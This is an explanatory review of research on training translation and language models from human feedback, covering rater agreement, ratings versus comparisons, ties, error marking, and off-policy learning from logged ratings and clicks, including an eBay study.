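α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same translation. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the collection, whichever translations they belong to. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if their scores for the same translation differ as much as scores picked at random. Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.67, even for tentative conclusions.

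Suppose one rater gives four translations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the translations identically, but their scores always differ by a point, so the observed disagreement is 1. The expected disagreement is 3.43, which makes alpha 0.71. Standardising the scores (subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by each rater's standard deviation) makes the two sets identical and raises alpha to 1.

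| Judgments | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Comparisons, most disputed pairs removed | 0.352 | 0.572 |

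Raters agreed with one another about equally poorly in both tasks. Standardising improved the ratings significantly, but the researchers knew of no equivalent correction for comparisons. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 for ease on a ten-point scale, against 4.8 for rating. Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of error, and those who compared struggled when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

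The figures for the most consistent raters are clearly better for ratings than for comparisons, but the researchers used a different cut-off for each task, keeping 8 of the 16 people who rated and only 5 of the 14 who compared. When they removed disputed items instead of inconsistent people, comparisons did slightly better. The two alphas are also not quite on the same scale, because the version for comparisons uses only the order of the possible answers.

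### From judgments to a better translation system

The researchers tested each reward estimator on 1,314 new translations by correlating its ranking with that of a metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. The correlation was 0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then used the estimators to train the general translation system, whose earlier training had included no TED talks.

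| Feedback | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly without an estimator | 27.5 |
| Human comparisons, through an estimator | 27.8 |
| Human ratings, through an estimator | 28.1 |
| Simulated comparisons, through an estimator | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings, through an estimator | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

Training on references would have gained up to 7 points. Training on human ratings gained 1.1, almost as much as training on simulated ratings of the same 800 translations. The raters' inconsistency therefore reduced the gain very little here, whereas having only 800 judged translations reduced it by more than four points. But the researchers averaged each translation's ratings over several people, which removes much of the noise. A deployed system usually gets one judgment per output, so it would not have this advantage.

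Simulations by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suggest that ratings did better than comparisons because they provide more training information. A score carries more information than a choice, and 800 translations make 800 training examples for ratings but only 400 for comparisons. Simulated feedback contains no human inconsistency, yet the estimator trained on simulated ratings still did about twice as well as the one trained on simulated comparisons (0.26 against 0.13). Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler concluded instead that reliable feedback makes a better estimator and therefore a better translation system, but greater reliability helped little in their experiment. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raised agreement from 0.282 to 0.506, but the estimator's correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 and BLEU stayed at 28.1.

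The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred carefully collected ratings can improve a translation system, and that comparisons are not automatically more reliable. It is weak evidence that ratings are better than comparisons, because the final difference was only 0.3 BLEU, in one language pair and one type of text, and nobody asked human judges whether the resulting translations differed.

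### Why chatbot developers ask for comparisons

Developers of chatbots mostly collected comparisons instead of ratings. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they avoided numerical ratings because they feared noise, differences in how people use a scale, and the mental effort of putting a number on quality. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a method based on comparisons in 1927. It assumes that people judge more reliably when they see two things side by side.

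Annotators differ widely in how they use rating scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both ratings and comparisons of aesthetic quality. On a five-point scale, the average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous. One annotator gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 only 10% of the time, another 81%. Comparisons produced rankings closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 for individual annotators, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings, though the ranges overlap a good deal. Annotators also differed in how they made comparisons, since some never declared a tie and others did so in up to a quarter of cases.

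The results in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also favour comparisons. Eight people judged how well captions fitted images, and they were faster and agreed with each other more when making comparisons than when giving ratings. To measure agreement fairly, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons and left out ties. This removed the effect of some people rating more strictly than others, so something else must have made the direct comparisons more consistent.

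*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test, in which the same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. In the standard method, they marked the errors in one translation and labeled each as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second method, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only chose the better of two. For all three methods, the researchers calculated alpha from which translation won or whether the two tied, so the values are directly comparable.

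| Task | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 | Standard |
| Mark errors in two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | About 20% more |
| Choose the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 | About 60% less |

Choosing the better of two translations hardly improved agreement over scoring them one at a time, but it took less than half the time, so a developer could collect about two and a half times as many judgments for the same budget. Marking errors in two translations side by side improved agreement the most, perhaps because the translators could see when both contained the same mistake. For Chinese to English, they marked a shared error in the same place 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together.

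Professionals agreed about as poorly as the students in 2018. But Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes the task harder, so the low agreement does not mean that professionals are no better than students.

Agreement between raters may depend more on how concrete the question is than on whether it asks for a rating or a comparison. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports that the same group of workers agreed more when marking specific kinds of error in long answers than when comparing whole answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, while writing a reference answer took about fifteen.

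### Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing

Agreement between raters is of limited value if the question leads them all to attend to the wrong thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, people and language models both rated and compared the same responses, and the preferences implied by their ratings disagreed with their direct choices 60% of the time. Ties, such as two equal ratings, probably account for much of this figure, since two random choices would disagree only half of the time if both had to name a winner. But people also valued different things when rating than when comparing. They sometimes gave the higher score to the response that packed in more information, then chose the more accurate one when they saw both together.

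Comparisons can be more easily swayed than ratings by irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to responses judged by language models. The additions changed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. When two responses are equally good, a superficial difference may be the only basis for choosing between them. People may be less easily distracted than the models, or distracted by other things, so the percentages do not carry over to human raters.

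The evaluation format also affects which model appears better. *Peering Through Preferences* found that a model trained on comparisons beat one trained on ratings when judges compared outputs, but not when they rated them. A study that uses comparisons for both training and evaluation therefore favors its own method.

### Asking how much better

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) was the first chatbot study to compare reward estimators trained on ratings with estimators trained on comparisons of exactly the same responses. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response in a pair from 0 to 4, then said which was better and by how much ("slightly better", "better" or "much better"). The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter estimators on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 tasks in which an estimator must score the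 better of two responses higher.

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. With this weighting, comparisons did about as well as ratings, since a difference of 0.3 points is within the range of chance on a test of this size. Using the same strength labels to require a wider gap between the two scores gained nothing over plain comparisons, so the labels helped only when used as weights.

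Ratings and comparisons also complemented each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. However, the combined estimator used two sets of labels for every pair, and the study did not test whether spending the same effort on more ratings would have worked as well.

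Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.878 for their final comparisons and 0.791 for their helpfulness ratings, on a measure that, like alpha, corrects for chance. Agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.489. To get from the raw set to the final one, they kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, and then dropped another 22% whose average showed no clear winner. Discarding disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so the 0.878 mostly reflects the filtering. The raw figure is a better guide to the agreement a developer can expect from annotators.

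Amounts of money provide a finer scale. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, five annotators stated how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. They estimated that this took them 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal.

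A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the winners. This shows that annotators were somewhat consistent in the amounts they gave, though the test favours the model trained on the quantity it had to predict. The researchers also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot prompts. If these findings hold up, learning the size of a preference is worth the extra time.

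### What to do with ties

Annotators often see no difference between two outputs. Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look more closely. Meta discarded pairs of similar quality before training its Llama 3 language models with DPO. This wastes paid judgments, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that translation and summarization both got worse when they added near-ties to the training data with one output labelled as the winner.

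They tried replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with one that the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, which assumes that a judge cannot perceive very small differences:

P(B beats A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + ν × e^r(A))

The constant ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues used ν = 3, which makes equally good outputs tie half the time. In the earlier example, where A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.9, B wins 35% of the time, A wins 17%, and they tie 48%. In training, a win widens the gap between the two outputs' scores, and a tie pushes the gap towards zero.

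With this change, adding ties no longer made the models worse, and the trained models stayed closer to the starting model. A tie thus discourages the model from changing its existing balance between two outputs. Adding ties did not clearly improve the models, however, and the ties were artificial. In translation, they were the two outputs with the closest automatic scores, and in summarization, they were the pairs that an earlier DPO model separated least. Human annotators may declare ties for other reasons, including fatigue.

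### Unreliable raters and genuine disagreement

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler checked raters against themselves, which requires paying them to judge some items twice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability without repeated judgements. Its method guesses the true preference for each pair and calculates how often each annotator's labels match these guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Because the method treats the true preferences as uncertain, it does not penalise an annotator heavily for disagreeing on a pair that everyone found difficult. It also removes pairs it estimates to be ties.

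The method assumes that each pair has one true answer, so it will classify a rater with unusual but perfectly consistent tastes as unreliable. The 2018 filter would have kept that person. Comparing raters with one another therefore works for factual errors, on which they ought to agree, while checking each rater's self-consistency is safer where tastes differ.

Removing disagreement may also leave gaps in what a reward estimator learns. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' judgments of answers to open-ended questions matched human judgments substantially less well where annotators disagreed with each other, for both ratings and comparisons. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models mainly on examples that people agree about.

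### Feedback on parts of an output

Raters can also say which part of an output is wrong, which directly addresses the credit assignment problem. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tested this on a semantic parser, a model that turns questions into database queries. The questions were about OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Few people can read the map's query language, and checking an answer by hand could mean counting 951 hotels in Paris. The researchers therefore translated each query into plain statements about the town, the kind of place and the type of question, and users marked each statement as right or wrong.

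Nine users judged 995 queries in this way, each query once. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, or about four and a half hours in total. The starting model, trained on 2,000 reference queries, had an F1 score of 57.5, which here measures how many questions it answered correctly.

| Training after the references | F1, 995 human judgments | F1, 22,765 simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.5 | 57.5 |
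| Fully correct queries, treated as new references | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| One verdict per query | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| A verdict on each part | 58.4 | 64.4 |

Users found at least one mistake in 464 of the queries. With a single right-or-wrong verdict, those queries score zero and the model learns nothing from them, but with verdicts on the parts, it can still learn from whatever was correct. Human feedback on parts improved the parser by one point, or about 0.2 points per hour of users' time. Its lead over whole-query verdicts was small and not statistically significant with human judgments, but was significant with the larger simulated log. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right database category. For example, the parser learned to look for florists under "florist" instead of under land used for shops.

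The saving in effort was harder to establish in translation. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler trained one system on sentences that people had corrected and another on sentences in which people had only marked the wrong words. The second system learned from a score of 0.5 for each unmarked word and −0.5 for each marked one. Correcting a sentence takes about five times as long as marking it, so the researchers also trained a system on a fifth of the corrections, which took roughly as much effort as all the marks. They scored the results with BLEU and METEOR, which both compare translations with references.

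| Training data | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| The same marks, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Marking errors raised BLEU by 0.7 points, as much as all the corrections did and more than three times as much as corrections that took the same effort. The METEOR gains from marking and correcting were equal for the same effort. Random marks produced about half of the METEOR gain, so part of the benefit came from further training on the model's own translations of TED talks. In the researchers' learning curves, which used a third metric, marking did better only once the total annotation time exceeded about five and a half hours.

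Three bilingual raters then compared 120 translations from each trained system with the starting model's, excluding identical pairs. They preferred the system trained on marks in 43% of cases and the starting model in 36%. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%. Both improvements are modest, and corrections may have a slight advantage that BLEU did not detect.

Knowing where the errors were also helped little. Replacing each sentence's marks with a single score, the share of words marked wrong, lowered BLEU by only 0.1. But annotators still had to find the errors to produce that score. A quick star rating would take less time but might be less accurate.

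These results also weaken the link between how reliable feedback is and how well a model learns from it. Annotators agreed much less about how much of a sentence to mark (alpha 0.20) than about how much to correct (alpha 0.54), yet the two systems had the same BLEU. One reason may be that people can mark different but real errors in the same sentence, which lowers agreement without misleading the model. When they could choose, annotators chose marking for 62% of sentences, although 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

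### Repeated rounds of judgment

All of these experiments collected judgments of the model's outputs only once, before training on those judgments. In their 2023 work on question answering, Gao and colleagues alternated between collecting feedback and training. People asked the system questions and gave feedback on the passage it highlighted as an answer. The researchers updated the model on this feedback and used the new version in the next round, so each round's feedback covered mistakes the model still made. The answers improved over time with different amounts of initial training data, and the approach also showed promise for adapting a model to a new subject.

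Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, obtained a similar result with an agent that carries out written instructions in a shared task. Users gave positive or negative signals while watching it work, and its accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points. These gains are much larger than Lawrence and Riezler's one-point gain, but they took thousands of interactions, and each new version of the model could be rewarded for successes that the previous one had never produced.

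## Learning from logged ratings and clicks

Users of a popular product produce far more judgments than any group of recruited raters, but developers seldom update a model after each one, preferring to train on logs. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, consider live updates too risky because some users give malicious or unrepresentative feedback and a system can misinterpret honest feedback. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, add that live updates slow the service down and that companies want to test a new version before users see it.

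The logged outputs came from an earlier model, so the log over-represents the outputs that model was likely to produce. Commercial translation systems also tend to show only their most probable translation, because showing others would give some users a worse one. Researchers call this deterministic logging, and it means the log contains no feedback on alternative translations.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

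Let μ be the model that produced the log and p the model in training. The new model's expected score is

J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y | x) gives the same quantity in another form:

J = Σ μ(y | x) × [ p(y | x) / μ(y | x) ] × r(y)

This is an average over the old model's outputs, which are the ones in the log, so developers can estimate the new model's score by multiplying each logged score by p/μ and taking the mean. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting or importance sampling, and the old model's probability μ is called the output's propensity.

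In the earlier three-output example, the old model produced A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and users scored them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. A log of 100 outputs would contain about 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs, with a mean score of 0.53. Suppose the new model's probabilities are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The weights are 0.67 for A, 1.83 for B and 0.5 for C, and the weighted mean is 0.665, which is the mean score the new model would get if users saw its outputs. For training, the learner multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by the same weights.

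The estimate is unbiased only if the old model had some chance of producing every output that the new one can produce. Even then, it can be very noisy. If the old model produced B once in a thousand draws and the new one produces it half the time, every logged B has a weight of 500, and a log of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no B. Long outputs make the noise worse because the weight of an output is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the new model gives each token 10% more probability than the old one, a 20-token output has a weight of 6.7 and a 100-token output has a weight of nearly 14,000.

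### When every logged output had a probability of 1

If the product always shows A, A's propensity is 1, and the log contains 100 As with a score of 0.4. The weighted mean for the new model is 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16, although its true score is still 0.665. The calculation in effect gives B and C a score of zero. B's weight would be 0.55 divided by zero, and the log has no Bs to weight. Training on this estimate would push the model towards always producing A.

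When every propensity is 1, the weights are the new model's probabilities. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, call the resulting objective deterministic propensity matching. It is the average of r(y) × p(y | x) over the log.

The objective is flawed because, if no score is negative, raising the probability of any logged output can only increase the average, however bad the output. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the objective is maximized when every logged output with a positive score has a probability of 1. Recording true propensities doesn't prevent this when each input occurs in the log only once, as most sentences do, because each logged output can then reach a probability of 1 without lowering the probability of another.

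### Reweighting and reward estimation: a two-output example

Suppose the log contains translations of two different sentences, a good translation with a score of 0.9 and a bad one with a score of 0.2. The table shows three objectives for different versions of the new model.

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain objective | Reweighted | With a reward estimator |
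|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The plain objective is highest when the model always repeats both translations. Dropping the bad one lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler's first repair is to divide the plain objective by the average probability of the logged outputs:

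Σ r(y) × p(y | x) / Σ p(y | x)

The result is a weighted average of the logged scores, so giving more probability to a bad translation now lowers it. But the last two rows both have a value of 0.90, because the reweighted objective reaches its maximum as soon as the bad translation's probability is zero, even if the model hardly ever produces the good one. The objective also doesn't depend on where the freed probability goes, so the model might replace the bad translation with a worse one.

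Their second repair adds a reward estimator trained on the log. For each log entry, the objective becomes

(r(y) − r̂(y)) × p̄(y | x) + Σ r̂(y′) × p(y′ | x)

Here r̂ is the estimator's score, p̄ is the reweighted probability of the logged output, and the sum covers all possible outputs y′. The sum is the new model's expected score according to the estimator, and the first term corrects for the estimator's errors on logged outputs. In the table's last column, each sentence has one alternative translation that no user has seen. The estimator scores the good translation's alternative at 0.3 and the bad one's at 0.7, and its scores for the logged translations are correct. The objective is now highest when the model keeps the good translation and replaces the bad one. If the estimator had scored the bad translation's alternative at 0.1, the objective would have been highest when the model kept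 the bad translation.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a baseline, the average reward, which is 0.55 here. The good translation then counts as 0.35 and the bad one as −0.35, so training lowers the bad one's probability. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence recommend this for non-negative scores such as stars. They also suggest using small learning rates and stopping early, before the model reaches the degenerate solution. None of these measures determines what replaces a bad output. Only the estimator does, and its usefulness depends on how accurately it predicts rewards for outputs that nobody has judged.

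### Simulated logs in translation

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested the repairs on statistical translation systems. They logged the most probable translation of each of 122,000 sentences from TED talks and 30,000 from news, and scored each translation against a hidden reference.

| Training on the log | BLEU, German to English (TED) | BLEU, French to English (news) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.76 | 25.27 |
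| Reweighting | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| Reweighting and an estimator | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| The same, with the estimator scaled to reduce noise | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| References | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best method closed 72% of the gap to training on references on TED talks and 40% on news. The estimator helped even though its scores for single sentences were off by an average of 15 BLEU points on TED talks and 11 on news. These errors largely cancelled out, so its average over many sentences was within a point of the true value.

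The researchers also repeated the TED experiment with randomly sampled translations and true propensities. The best method gained 2.09 points with the sampled translations, compared with 2.02 from the deterministic log. They attribute the deterministic log's similar result to implicit exploration. The system always translates a given sentence the same way, but it can translate the same word differently in different sentences. A log can therefore contain both "dicker" and "dichter" as translations of one word, with scores that show where each belongs.

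This probably worked so well because the systems had only 12 to 14 adjustable weights, which thousands of varied sentences can easily determine. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues repeated the news experiment with a neural system. The plain reweighted method gained nothing. Adding an estimator raised BLEU from 27.55 to 28.20, 13% of the way to the 32.48 reached by training on references.

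Reweighting is also harder with neural models. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler computed the denominator over batches of at least 10,000 sentences, far more than fit in memory when training a large network. In their work on map queries, Lawrence and Riezler avoided this problem by computing the denominator over the whole log with a slightly older copy of the model and refreshing it up to four times per pass through the data. With one verdict per query, this raised F1 from 61.8 to 62.9 on the large simulated log but made no difference on the small human log.

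Researchers can also use a log to predict how well a new system will do before anyone uses it. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tried this with 10,000 randomly sampled translations. Their estimates missed the true BLEU score by 1 to 8 points on average, depending on the method and the subject. The training gains were about 2 points at most, so these estimates are too rough to determine whether a new version is better than the old one.

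### Training on well-rated outputs as if they were references

A simpler method is to train with maximum likelihood on only the outputs that users rated highly. This requires no propensities and works with ordinary training code.

There is a mathematical justification for this method. For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the weight p/μ gives a lower bound on the new model's expected score, provided that no score is negative:

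J ≥ Σ μ(y | x) × r(y) × [ 1 + log p(y | x) − log μ(y | x) ]

Only the term r(y) × log p(y | x) depends on the new model, so maximum likelihood training on logged outputs, weighted by their scores r(y), raises a lower bound on the expected score. If good outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, this is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood training on only the good outputs.

The lower bound is exact when the new model gives an output the same probability as the old one, and it loosens as the two probabilities diverge. If the new model is five times as likely to produce an output, the true weight is 5 but the bound uses 2.6. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method by Qin and Springenberg that tightens the bound by restoring importance weights, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8 to limit noise.

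The method's main weakness is that it discards outputs users rated poorly and trains the model to repeat the rest. If the ratings are unreliable, the model only learns to imitate the old system, which can be mistaken for learning from feedback. The eBay study included a control for distinguishing the two.

### Star ratings at eBay

Spanish-speaking shoppers on eBay saw machine translations of English product titles. Those who moved the mouse over a title were shown the original and asked to rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. For the 34% of titles with more than one rating, they averaged the ratings. More than half of the titles had an average of five stars.

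To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators independently rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' ratings (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so this doesn't prove that the shoppers were wrong. Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly accepting high ratings and rejecting low ones, and they agreed with one another more than the first group did (a kappa of 0.45).

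Shoppers gave one star to the translation of a product title for bean seeds in three colours, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. Shoppers may give a low rating because they are annoyed with the picture, the product or the purchase, and some may have rated maliciously. Product titles are also difficult to judge because most are strings of keywords rather than sentences.

The researchers then used the ratings to train a neural system that had never seen product titles.

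| Training on the log | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings, reweighted | 28.19 |
| The same ratings, shuffled among the titles | 28.19 |
| Star ratings, with a reward estimator | 28.41 |
| All logged translations, treated as references | 34.47 |
| Five-star translations, treated as references | 34.35 |
| A random subset of about the same size, treated as references | 34.16 |

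Shuffling gives each translation a rating that belongs to some other title. If the real ratings had contained usable information, they should have produced a better model than the shuffled ones, but the two models scored the same.

Adding an estimator made the translations worse in a way that BLEU did not show. The number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. The estimator still gave the trained model a higher average score than the starting model, because it overrated translations with serious faults. The model had been over-optimized against an estimator that had learned very little. The estimator's predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with held-out ratings, compared with 0.88 for an estimator of the same design trained on simulated scores.

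The training method could work on product titles. When the researchers replaced the stars with scores computed from hidden references, the reweighted method reached 30.19 BLEU, and shuffling those scores brought it back to 28.20. With an estimator, it reached 31.11. However, the starting model had produced the translations in the simulated log, whereas eBay's production system had produced the ones shoppers rated, and this mismatch may explain some of the failure. The estimator's poor predictions still suggest that the ratings were the main problem.

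Training on five-star titles gained almost 6 points, which on its own would look like a success for user feedback. But a random subset of about the same size, in which 55% of the titles had five stars, gained nearly as much. The difference of 0.19 points was not statistically significant, and using every logged translation regardless of its rating worked slightly better than either. (All three runs combined maximum likelihood with a reward for resembling the logged translation. Maximum likelihood alone reached 31.98.)

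The gain came from copying the production system, which handled product titles better than the starting model did. That would be of little use to eBay, which already had that system. If a company trained its current model on that model's own log, it would have no better system to copy, so any gain would have to come from the ratings.

### Search queries as feedback

The study's other signal came from shoppers' clicks, which were not meant as ratings. A shopper types a query in Spanish, and the site translates it into English to find matching products. It then shows the shopper the product titles translated into Spanish. When the shopper clicks on a title, the site stores the title with the query.

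For example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The site found a suitable product but translated "lock" in its title as "cerradura", a word for a door lock. The query contained the right word, so Kreutzer and colleagues measured query recall, the share of the query's words that appear in the translated title. Query recall in this example was one half.

They discarded cases where the translated query was identical to the original or shared hardly any words with the English title. This left 164,065 clicked titles, 15% of the collection. In training, the model sampled five translations per title, and each word received a reward if it matched a word in the query, with some allowance for spelling. The researchers combined this reward with maximum likelihood on the logged translations, because otherwise the model would have learned to produce only the query words.

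| Model | BLEU on product titles | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Production system (the logged translations) | Not reported | 65.33 |
| Trained to imitate the logged translations | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Trained with word-by-word query matching as well | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Imitation again accounted for most of the improvement, including 17 of the 22 points gained in recall and nearly all of the BLEU gain. Query matching added 4.9 points of recall and 0.13 of BLEU. Most importantly, it raised the model's recall to 2.8 points above that of the production system that generated the log, whereas imitation alone left it below that system.

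The signal worked partly because shoppers wanted to find something and so had a good reason to write accurate queries, while people who rated translations gained nothing from rating them accurately. The queries were also more than weak feedback because they contained correct words, so "candado" is in effect a one-word reference written by a native speaker.

Query matching also avoids the central problem of deterministic logging. A star rating applies only to the translation the user saw, but a program can compare a query with any translation the new model produces. The model could therefore try out different translations without showing anyone an inferior title.

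Word-level rewards addressed credit assignment, since a single score for a whole title would have rewarded every word in it equally. In one title for surgical equipment, the starting model translated "drill" as "perforadora" and "attachment" as "adjuntos". After training with query matching, it chose "taladro" and "accesorio", the words used in one of the references. When the researchers used queries only to select whole titles, keeping those that contained every query word, BLEU was 34.17, about the same as for a random subset (34.13). But they did not train a model on sentence-level recall scores, so the study cannot separate the benefit of word-level rewards from that of scoring new translations.

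Training did not help in this way with words that shoppers do not search for. In a title for make-up brushes, the trained model correctly wrote "brochas" for brushes, but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. The researchers did not test whether shoppers found products more easily or bought more.

### Good and bad outputs in recent work on language models

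After the eBay study, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence advised developers to collect feedback without disrupting the user's work, for instance by treating an edit as criticism. They also thought reward estimators were promising, but warned that nobody had yet measured how much bias the estimators would introduce.

More recent studies show how much a model can lose by learning only from good outputs, and why learning from bad ones is dangerous. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that applies the policy gradient to a log without propensity weights. A bad output with a score of −1 then contributes −log p(y | x) to the objective. This term grows without limit as the output's probability falls, from 6.9 at one in a thousand to 13.8 at one in a million. Each pass over the log pushes the probability down further and can eventually damage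 the whole model. In on-policy learning, this pressure disappears because the model stops sampling the bad output.

Their solution leaves good outputs at full weight and multiplies the weight of bad ones by p/μ, capped at 1. As the new model becomes less likely to produce a bad output, that output's influence on training fades. They tested this on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. Without propensity weights, accuracy rose and then collapsed, until most outputs no longer contained a readable answer. Training on correct solutions alone was stable, but its final accuracy was well below the new method's.

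Accuracy peaked when correct solutions made up only 10% to 20% of the effective training data. Developers can set this proportion by choosing which solutions to include or by changing the baseline. A constant baseline only reduces noise in on-policy training, but in training on a log without full propensity weights, it also changes the balance between good and bad examples, so the average score is not necessarily the best baseline.

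Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, also found bad outputs useful. Two small language models chose an answer from a list of options, and a simulated log recorded whether each choice was right. With 5,000 interactions on a dataset of bank customers' questions, training the model's stated probability to match these outcomes beat training only on confirmed answers by 2.6 percentage points. The model trained only on confirmed answers was also overconfident. About 6% of the answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 95% were wrong, compared with 1.4% for the model trained on both right and wrong answers.

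Propensity weights made no difference in Yuan's experiment. If a model is flexible enough to predict the outcome of every choice, the correct prediction doesn't depend on how often the logging model made that choice. But the log has to contain those choices, and Yuan's logging model chose at random 10% of the time.

The verdicts behind these results were always correct. When Yuan reversed some of them at random, a correction based on the known error rate undid most of the damage to the model's stated probabilities. Developers rarely know this rate for real users. At eBay, annotators mostly disagreed with the low ratings, so low ratings may be the least reliable part of a real log. Developers should check a sample by hand before training on them.

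### Missing propensities and missing alternatives

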